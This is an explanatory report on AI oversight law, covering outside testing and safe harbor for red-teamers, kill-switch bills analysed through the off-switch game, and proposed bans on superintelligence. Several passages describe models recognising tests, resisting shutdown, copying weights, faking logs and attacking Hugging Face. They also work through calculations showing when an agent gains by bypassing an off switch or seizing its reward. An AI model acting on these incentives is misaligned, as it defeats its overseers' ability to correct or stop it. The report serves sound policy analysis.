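In September, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were writing a bill. Thune had said it would address "catastrophic risks", and Klobuchar wanted companies to "work with government experts to verify and test models". Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the Department of Commerce, also pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. If government experts do the testing, developers don't choose or pay their examiners, but the government has to hire people whom AI companies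 can pay far more.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Registered auditors and embedded assessors work with a company's consent. Outside testers also find many faults, but they may break the company's terms of service by looking for them. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb, for example, a tester has to ask it, and the company's filters cannot easily tell that request from a malicious one. The tester may lose their account or be sued.

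In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers for work done in good faith and disclosed responsibly, and to protect them from having their accounts suspended for it. They argued that companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because a company can favour researchers it expects to be friendly.

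The request soon reached California, where two of Longpre's co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, worked on the first panel's report. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal protection for independent researchers, but neither SB 53 nor the two laws of September 2026 included it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report their own employer, but it does not protect outsiders who test a model.

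AB 1405 could make independent verification harder. Read literally, from 2029 it forbids any unregistered person to audit whether a company's controls meet state law. That could include a university researcher working unasked and without pay. A court might well read the ban more narrowly, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. An exemption for unpaid research would remove the doubt.

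The request had more success in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure and not deliberately disrupting the service. But each company selects these evaluators by its own published criteria, so the promise does not cover the uninvited testers Longpre and colleagues were most concerned about.

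### Are the tests good enough to certify a model?

Technical experts doubt that anyone can yet certify that an AI model is safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about both the state of the science and the independence of evaluators. One reason for doubt is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem Apollo Research encountered with Claude 4.6.

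Certification can become much less reliable if dangerous models learn to recognise the verifier's test. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten models submitted to a verifier is dangerous, and that the test catches 70% of the dangerous models while wrongly failing 5% of the safe ones. Of every 1,000 models, 30 dangerous and 855 safe ones pass, so about 3.4% of certified models are dangerous. If dangerous models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, 80 pass, and about 8.6% of certified models are dangerous, only slightly below the 10% among untested models.

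Anthropic has moved towards compulsory testing. In 2024 the company wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and favoured trying out a testing regime first. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory third-party testing of powerful models in four areas, including loss of control, with power to block a release. He based the proposal on aircraft certification. However, aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations, and an aircraft does not behave differently when it is being inspected, as an AI model might. His best argument is that the risks have grown too serious to wait for better tests.

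Lawyers have two other worries. One is capture, in which a verifier gradually adopts the outlook of the companies it is supposed to check. Laux's warning that auditors can have the wrong incentives applies here too. The other is that a company may gain legal protection it has not earned. With the figures above, the first version of SB 813 would have given the developers of all 80 dangerous models a presumption of reasonable care. People injured by those models would have had to rebut that presumption, even though the certificate behind it was very weak evidence of safety.

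Some lawyers support outside verification, and Hadfield is one of its main advocates. Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, told Reuters that independent audits and "appropriately calibrated" review before release both have a place. The two sets of concerns point to a similar remedy, in which a verifier reports which tests it ran, what it found and what it could not examine, without declaring the model safe. AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe the limits of their work and any gaps in their access. Such a report could help a regulator even while the tests are immature, but under the present law only the audited company is sure to receive it.

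## Shutdown research and "kill switch" laws

A regulator who learns from a verifier that a model is dangerous needs a way to stop it. Politicians call this a "kill switch", a phrase that covers both a developer's technical ability to turn a model off and a shutdown authority, the legal power to order the developer to do so. The stop function in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is narrower because it lets an overseer halt a single high-risk system. Computer scientists started by asking whether a capable system would let people turn it off.

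### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing wondered whether people could keep intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later researchers pointed out that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, even if nobody programs it to survive, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

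Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including a decision to turn it off. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a system's goals so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes the best result of this approach as a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off. The paper aims instead for a system with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

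The off-switch game models the shutdown problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot tries to benefit the person but is not certain what would. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, or turn itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as a move by nature, in which chance sets the value of the action and only the person knows what it is.

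Suppose that an AI agent is tidying a company's files and considers deleting a folder. It estimates a 60% chance that this would help, with a value of +10, and a 40% chance that it would do harm, with a value of −20. Its choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- turning itself off: 0
- waiting for a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person allows the deletion if it would help and stops it if it would not, so waiting keeps the gain and removes the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice whatever the particular numbers, as long as the system assigns some probability to both help and harm and the person judges correctly. Even an agent that assigns a 99% probability to a benefit does slightly better by waiting, with an expected value of 9.9 rather than 9.7.

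### When the incentive fails

An agent that is certain the deletion is worth +10 has nothing to learn from the person. If the person presses the switch by mistake 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and acting at once is worth 10, so the agent does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system with no doubt about the value of its action has a reason to wait only if the person never makes a mistake.

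Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the person judges wrongly in a share e of cases, whether the action is good or bad. For the agent in the first example, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than turning itself off if e is below about 43%. For the agent that is 99% sure, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e and acting at once is worth 9.7, so waiting is better only if e is below about 2%. A confident agent therefore has a reason to bypass even a fairly reliable person.

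The paper gives a general formula for a system whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c

The action's expected value to the system is μ, and the variance σ² measures the system's uncertainty about that value. The factor r measures how closely the person's decisions follow the action's true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the system's best guess. The part after the minus sign is what the system would lose if the switch went off at random.

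Designers cannot solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a system with no idea what they want cannot choose a useful action. In the paper's simulations, the system was most useful when its doubt matched the real uncertainty, and adding doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more options. A machine is also sometimes right to resist being switched off. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch.

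The model covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide for itself. The theorem also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit its user, which developers cannot yet confirm for the models they train. Tests since 2025 have found that some AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down. A law that only requires a switch therefore does not ensure that a model will not interfere with it.

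### A research term in a bill

A full shutdown is the most drastic of several possible responses to a dangerous model. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a plan for developers who discover a danger after releasing a model. The plan covers preparation, monitoring, carrying out a correction and recovering from it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists their five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down.

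Three years later the term appeared in Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act whose title includes "graduated deployment-corrections framework". It lists measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down. It also adds a measure that is not among the five, moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

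A shared technical term is stronger evidence that the research reached the drafters than a shared idea would be, since the same idea could have arisen twice. It does not show who brought the research to them. Ted Lieu, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, is among the three members of Congress with a computer science degree.

The report from California's first expert panel, by contrast, kept SB 1047's idea of protecting whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The kill switch idea returned in Newsom's order of September 2026.

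### Four texts compared

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. On the same day, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft on independent verification and contains its own emergency power.

| Text | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | Which copies | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | No official; the developer decides | Not applicable | Those the developer directly controls | Not applicable |
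| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A "covered incident" has occurred | Those run by large companies that offer the model to others | Petition to the Secretary, or review by a federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Those the developer is developing, deploying or using internally | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts |
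| California's November 2026 recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | Those the developer and its cloud providers can stop | Court challenge, with the order in force meanwhile |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The duty covered models that companies directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026). This limit made the duty possible to meet, but it excluded copies that others had downloaded.

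#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It must be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or selected ones, and shut the system down. The Secretary can order any of these steps after deciding that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

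- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended behaviour by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

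The fourth kind is very broad. It would include a customer service agent that hands out refunds to improve its own ratings, because nobody intended the agent to pursue that goal. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary could not justify shutting down a whole model over a few refunds.

None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means adversarial testing in a controlled environment. In the sponsors' main example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that no covered incident had occurred. The Secretary could answer that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". SB 53's exclusion for testing is narrower.

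The bill's draft text is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack therefore probably did not shape the wording, though it helped the sponsors make their case.

The bill has two other gaps. It covers only companies that offer the technology to others, which may exclude models used only internally. It also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is slow if the Secretary needs to use an emergency power.

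#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its internal use, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

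*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also gives the Secretary a source of warnings by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The requirement covers only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, so the Secretary would depend on other sources for warnings about smaller laboratories.

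#### California's recommendations

California's agency would let officials act before any harm occurs if a developer could not or would not contain its model. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, UA.News reports. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

The plan is more specific about engineering than the two federal bills. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that developers and their cloud providers would together prepare containment procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent bodies would regularly test these procedures to make sure that models could not resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers.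 These tests come closest to the problem described in the off-switch game, because they check how the model responds as well as whether the switch works.

### Which copies a stop can reach

A popular model runs as many copies in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. Suppose that 20 hosts run a model, and that each has a 99% chance of carrying out a stop order within an hour. If the hosts fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is:

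0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Some copies would still be running after an hour in nearly one emergency out of five. Agreements with cloud providers, as California proposes, could raise the 99% figure, and regular drills would show which hosts are slow.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged roughly 3,500 actions a day over five days, so an official who spent one day gathering evidence and consulting two other departments would have given them time for about that many more. An automatic stop inside the laboratory would therefore do more to limit the damage than a government order, which is a backup for cases in which the developer fails to act.

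A shutdown order is also of little use against a copy that nobody can find. If an agent has moved its weights to a rented server, officials can order its developer to shut down the other copies, but not that one. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by counting a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, so the Secretary could act before a copy spread.

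#### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The copies can't then be recalled, because nobody keeps a register of who has downloaded them. California's report acknowledges how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers, according to Al Bayan. On this issue, the AI Kill Switch Act only directs the Secretary, when updating the bill's definitions, to consider how companies make weights available.

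Lieu has replied, in effect, that openly released models are not the immediate problem. In August, he said that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This is a good reason to start with closed models, but as open models improve, people could use them to attempt similar attacks.

Critics of AI regulation object to any power that might apply to open models. The blogger thezvi replies in *AI #179 Part 2* that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks while letting anyone release any open model they like. That is correct for the most dangerous capabilities, since a shutdown power cannot undo a release. An open model can only be controlled effectively before publication, and none of the four shutdown powers mainly controls publication.

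Open models can also help in an emergency. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, reports that Hugging Face used AI-assisted defences to stop the attack and its own open-source models to reconstruct it. An order to shut down many models at once could disable defenders' tools along with the dangerous system.

#### Services that depend on the model

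If a hospital used a model to sort test results and a bank used the same model to check payments for fraud, suddenly shutting it down would leave both without a tool their staff rely on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls for methods that reduce such disruption. It adds that withdrawing or altering a model makes it harder for scientists to reproduce research that used it.

Moving users to an earlier version of a model would keep services running only if that version does not have the same fault and the company has kept it ready for use. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider these transitions, and the risk to critical infrastructure, when setting the rules on shutdown capability. After a shutdown order, a company would have to notify users as far as practicable. A hospital that relies on the model would still need its own plan for working without it.

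An official who knows that a full shutdown would interrupt hospitals and banks may hesitate to order one, even when the evidence for it is strong. Smaller measures, such as blocking one capability, are easier to take early, which is the main practical argument for graduated powers.

### What engineers want to know

To engineers, saying that a system has a kill switch is a claim that someone has to test. They want to know who can turn the model off, how long this takes, which other systems stop working, and whether the model tries to prevent it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* calls an order that a company cannot carry out "a paper control", and recommends answering most of these questions in writing, then holding a tabletop exercise and, where possible, a live drill.

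There is little public evidence of how prepared companies are to contain a model. According to Cobo, a company that sells digital wallets for AI agents, an assessment by Guidelight AI Standards found that most of five leading laboratories had not published comprehensive plans for doing so. Laboratories may have plans that they keep private, partly because the details could help a model or an attacker defeat them. But outsiders cannot check unpublished plans, which is a reason to have an independent verifier check them in confidence.

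Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to issue rules on shutdown capability within 90 days, but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. Companies could therefore be required to have a kill switch about three months before the standards were published. The bill provides for checks after an order, through audits, telemetry or inspections, but unlike California's plan, it does not require regular tests beforehand.

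A drill can also mislead because, as in other safety evaluations, a model that recognises the exercise may allow a shutdown it would otherwise resist. Testers can reduce this risk by placing the off switch where the model should not be able to reach it, such as with the cloud provider, and then testing whether it can. Such a switch does not depend on the model's goals, unlike the incentive to allow shutdown in the off-switch game.

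### What lawyers want to know

American law usually requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes away something valuable, though officials may act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. All three proposed shutdown powers rely on this exception, but they protect companies differently.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued an order to reconsider it. The request does not suspend the order, and it counts as denied if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders and no conditions for lifting them. A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

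The FRONTIER Act gives companies more protection. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the company would not have to prove that its model was safe. These protections would take time and staff, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the wider system.

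California's proposal lies between the two. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The agency would need "compelling evidence," but Bureau of AI objects that neither California's "emergency" nor similar federal wording specifies what evidence would be enough. A judge might find a model's failure to stop during a drill inconclusive even if an engineer found it compelling. Listing example findings in the statute would help both engineers and judges.

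#### Misuse by the state

A government could also use the power to turn off a company's main product to punish a company it dislikes. The US government has already shown that it can get models taken offline without a special statute. According to Lieu (2026, *AI is already too powerful*), the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents.

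Lieu cites the episode in support of his bill because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that had no risk thresholds or intermediate steps. A lawyer worried about misuse could argue instead that the government already has too much room to act and that a new power would add to it. The FRONTIER Act would address this worry by making its emergency section the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June directive on those grounds. It would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, so Congress would have to reconcile the two before passing both.

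The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive was ambivalent about letting the Department of Homeland Security slow down or terminate a model. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. At Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum in November, legal scholars discussed what the breach reveals about how government should respond (Harvard Law Today, *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?*, 2026).

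An emergency shutdown also raises the compensation question posed in the 2024 agenda on law and AI safety. The four texts leave that question to the courts.

#### Jurisdiction

A stop order from one state could affect users everywhere, because a developer serves customers in many places from the same systems. California can give orders to companies based there, but a company could argue that the state has no authority over copies of its model running in Ireland or over a hospital in Texas that depends on them. Contradictory orders are less of a problem than contradictory technical standards, because a company could comply with both California and Washington by obeying the stricter order. The objection to state stop orders is that one state's officials would decide for users everywhere.

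It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act would block a state shutdown power. According to Trahan's summary, states could not impose new duties on transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The summary does not mention state emergency orders. Bureau of AI reports that a version updated in November would set a federal floor for state laws. It also reports that three other members of Congress released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. That bill would include a targeted emergency power and let states adopt stronger protections.

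Neither Congress nor California had enacted any of these powers by 5 December. Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January.

### Would a kill switch make companies hide problems?

Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear of "unwarranted shutdowns". The off-switch game helps explain this worry. A company that is sure its model is safe and thinks officials often make mistakes gains little by letting them decide whether to shut it down. Like the overconfident agent, it has a reason to avoid a shutdown, which it can do by not reporting the vulnerabilities it finds.

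The comparison is imperfect, because a company also wants profit and may hide a danger it knows is real. But it suggests that careful procedure helps safety as well as fairness. A company has less to lose by reporting if officials must show evidence, choose the mildest measure that works and correct their mistakes quickly.

Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, in which companies often find defects that customers and regulators cannot see. He sees recalls as a guide to balancing voluntary action with intervention. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies a small incentive to disclose their own violations, since the Secretary must consider whether they did so when setting a penalty. Disclosure does not protect a company from a shutdown order, which may cost it far more than the fine.

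## Proposals to prohibit or cap dangerous AI

A shutdown order is useful only while people can still carry it out. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short paper published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed that governments stop developers from building certain systems at all. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are computer scientists, while Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield work on law.

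### Why an agent might resist control

The paper is about long-term planning agents, which are designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to maximize that reward.

Cohen summarised the argument in a September 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast. Cohen said that a very advanced agent of this kind will be very good at maximising its reward, and that doing so also means removing anything that might interrupt the reward, including people who could switch the agent off.

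Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent running a company's servers earns 0.8 points of reward a day under supervision. It could instead try to seize the system that assigns its reward. The attempt takes 30 days, during which it earns nothing, and has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns the maximum of 1 point a day from then on. If it fails, people shut it down. Over T days, its two choices are worth:

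- accepting supervision: 0.8 × T
- attempting a takeover: 0.9 × (T − 30)

Staying under supervision and attempting a takeover are equally good options for an agent that plans 270 days ahead. An agent that plans a month ahead does better under supervision, but one that plans a year ahead does better by attempting the takeover (about 302 points against 292). If the chance of success were 80% or less, the attempt would never be worthwhile. The proposal therefore covers only agents that both plan over long periods and are capable enough to have a good chance of escaping control.

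The calculation assumes that the agent cares about the reward itself and not the work that the reward is meant to encourage. Cohen defended this assumption in an earlier paper, but the argument applies only if the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does and gathers information when the expected benefit justifies it. The agent must also be unable to rule out that it would benefit from interfering with its reward signal, and be able to try this without giving up much.

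People are a partial counterexample. Many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they asked for, and Cohen told Kraus that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. The argument is most doubtful on this point, because a trained model might likewise come to value something other than its reward. Cohen also accepts that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody knows how to build one reliably.

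### Why testing may not settle the question

Regulators usually test a product to find out whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, explains why this is hard with advanced AI agents. To learn whether a system would escape human control, testers have to give it a real chance to escape, which it might take. If they fake the chance, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it is released.

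Cohen expects faked tests to work on weaker agents and then fail suddenly. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a method catches every agent that tries to escape, but those results would not apply to the first agent that recognised the test.

Both problems have since occurred on a small scale, in the Hugging Face attack and in Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6. The models involved could not have taken over a country's infrastructure. The incidents support the paper's claims about testing more strongly than its prediction about what a more advanced agent would do.

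Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could show that such an agent was safe.

Cohen would allow, or even encourage, two kinds of AI system. The first only imitates human behaviour, so it would pursue goals about as competently as the people it copies. The second is an agent sealed in a room with its user that seeks only the reward it can earn before the door opens. It has no incentive to influence the outside world, although a business would find it inconvenient. In 2024 Cohen described language models as mostly imitators with some weak reinforcement learning. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption for imitators would now cover few leading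 models.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

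The definition had narrowed in three weeks. The summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* released with the announcement covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equalled people at law, medicine and programming but lagged behind them at most other work might have met that definition but not the later one.

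The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department and its approval before releasing each advanced system. The EU uses the same threshold, but a pause is a much heavier consequence to attach to such a crude measure.

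*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

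The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence justify it by citing the Hugging Face attack and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their technology outgrew their safeguards (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team.

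The bill was still in committee in November and was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new bill. The nonprofit ControlAI wrote the bill's text. Sobel told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". The *Science* paper has the same premise, but the bill's documents do not show that the premise came from the paper.

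The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft worded slightly differently from the introduced version, lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

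The draft would also restrict three kinds of precursor:

- resources, starting with computing power, whose main suppliers would have to record who uses it and report suspicious use
- skills, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons, when a system can do these things without meaningful human direction
- "accelerants", starting with automated AI research

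These precursors would matter more in practice than the definition of superintelligence. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into networks unaided, so that banks can find their own weaknesses. The model is far from superintelligent, but the training is designed to improve a precursor skill. Read literally, the draft treats that as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

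Inspectors could enter a laboratory and test its systems without letting the company watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. Ministers could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule.

The British government will not support the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers do not consider a ban the "right approach" but are exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

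### Caps and slower development

California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement is meant to address the danger of a model designing its own successor "without human input" and to make such work more transparent, according to the announcement carried by Random Lengths News. Hadfield, who advised the state, is the only person clearly linked to both the *Science* paper and this proposal, but the record does not show which adviser suggested the cap.

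| Proposal | What it would stop | What would trigger it | Maximum penalty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Highly capable long-term planning agents | Dangerous capabilities and training resources | Left open | Academic proposal |
| American bill | Superintelligence, plus a temporary pause on advanced AI | Performance or danger; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | 20 years in prison | In committee |
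| British bill | Superintelligence and some precursors | Danger to state authorities; gains in listed skills; automated AI research | Life imprisonment | Introduced, without government support |
| California's recommendation | Recursive self-improvement above a cap | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not law |

The phrase "without human input" would make a weak legal test, because a company could comply by having one employee approve each new design. Under ControlAI's stricter draft, automated research is a crime if an AI system shapes the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. But a researcher who approves hundreds of AI-written experiment plans a day may be as weak a check as the overseers psychologists have studied.

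A cap also needs a quantity to limit, and a state could choose, for example, the share of a laboratory's computing power that AI agents may use for experiments nobody has approved. If a laboratory used 1 million chip-hours a week and the cap was 10%, agents could use 100,000 of those hours for unapproved experiments. Inspectors could check this from usage logs if the agents could not fake them, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

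"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter with wide support among people in the industry, aims more to slow AI development than to prohibit it. According to Common Dreams, the letter asks the US government to lead the creation of an international body for this purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, has suggested a monitoring system that might support such a body. Developers would have to post information about their training runs to a public database in real time, so that academics, auditors and rival companies could raise the alarm. However, the database could also show less careful developers which methods work.

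OpenAI has proposed gradually raising limits on AI's abilities as safety techniques improve. That approach and the letter both allow development to continue, whereas Sanders and Casar would permanently forbid superintelligence.

### Can anyone measure what the law forbids?

A court would have to decide what counts as a superintelligence before it could convict someone of building one. Under the American definition, much depends on whether "human" performance means that of an ordinary person or of the best expert in each field. The British definition avoids that question but raises the testing problem again, because a court would need proof that a system could defeat the police and the army, and nobody can safely run that test.

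Cohen would forbid what leads to the dangerous system. Regulators would list capabilities that suggest an agent could escape control, and estimate the resources and training methods needed to produce such an agent. The *Science* paper also has an advantage over both bills because it defines the banned agent partly by how developers build it. An inspector can identify a training method from documents and code without running the agent.

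The resource estimate is much less certain. Asked about compute, Cohen called it "crude" and said the safe level might be 10 to the power of "20 something" or perhaps "30 something". Limits of 10²⁵ and 10³⁰ differ by a factor of 100,000, and the lower one would ban many of today's models while the higher one would ban none. He accepts that any workable limit will stop some harmless systems, and thinks it would be too risky for society to wait for a precise one.

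Training compute may also be the wrong quantity to regulate, since it leaves out the computation an agent uses while it works. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate instead. Autonomy is closer to the danger Cohen describes, because an agent that acts for months without approval has more opportunity to pursue a long plan. However, autonomy depends on how customers set an agent up, so a regulator could not check it before release as easily as training compute.

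### Would a ban work across borders?

Under ControlAI's draft, work done wholly outside the UK is not an offence, so a laboratory could move its training abroad. Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek an international ban. Cohen also suggests treaties with compliance checks, and limits on the chips available to countries that refuse.

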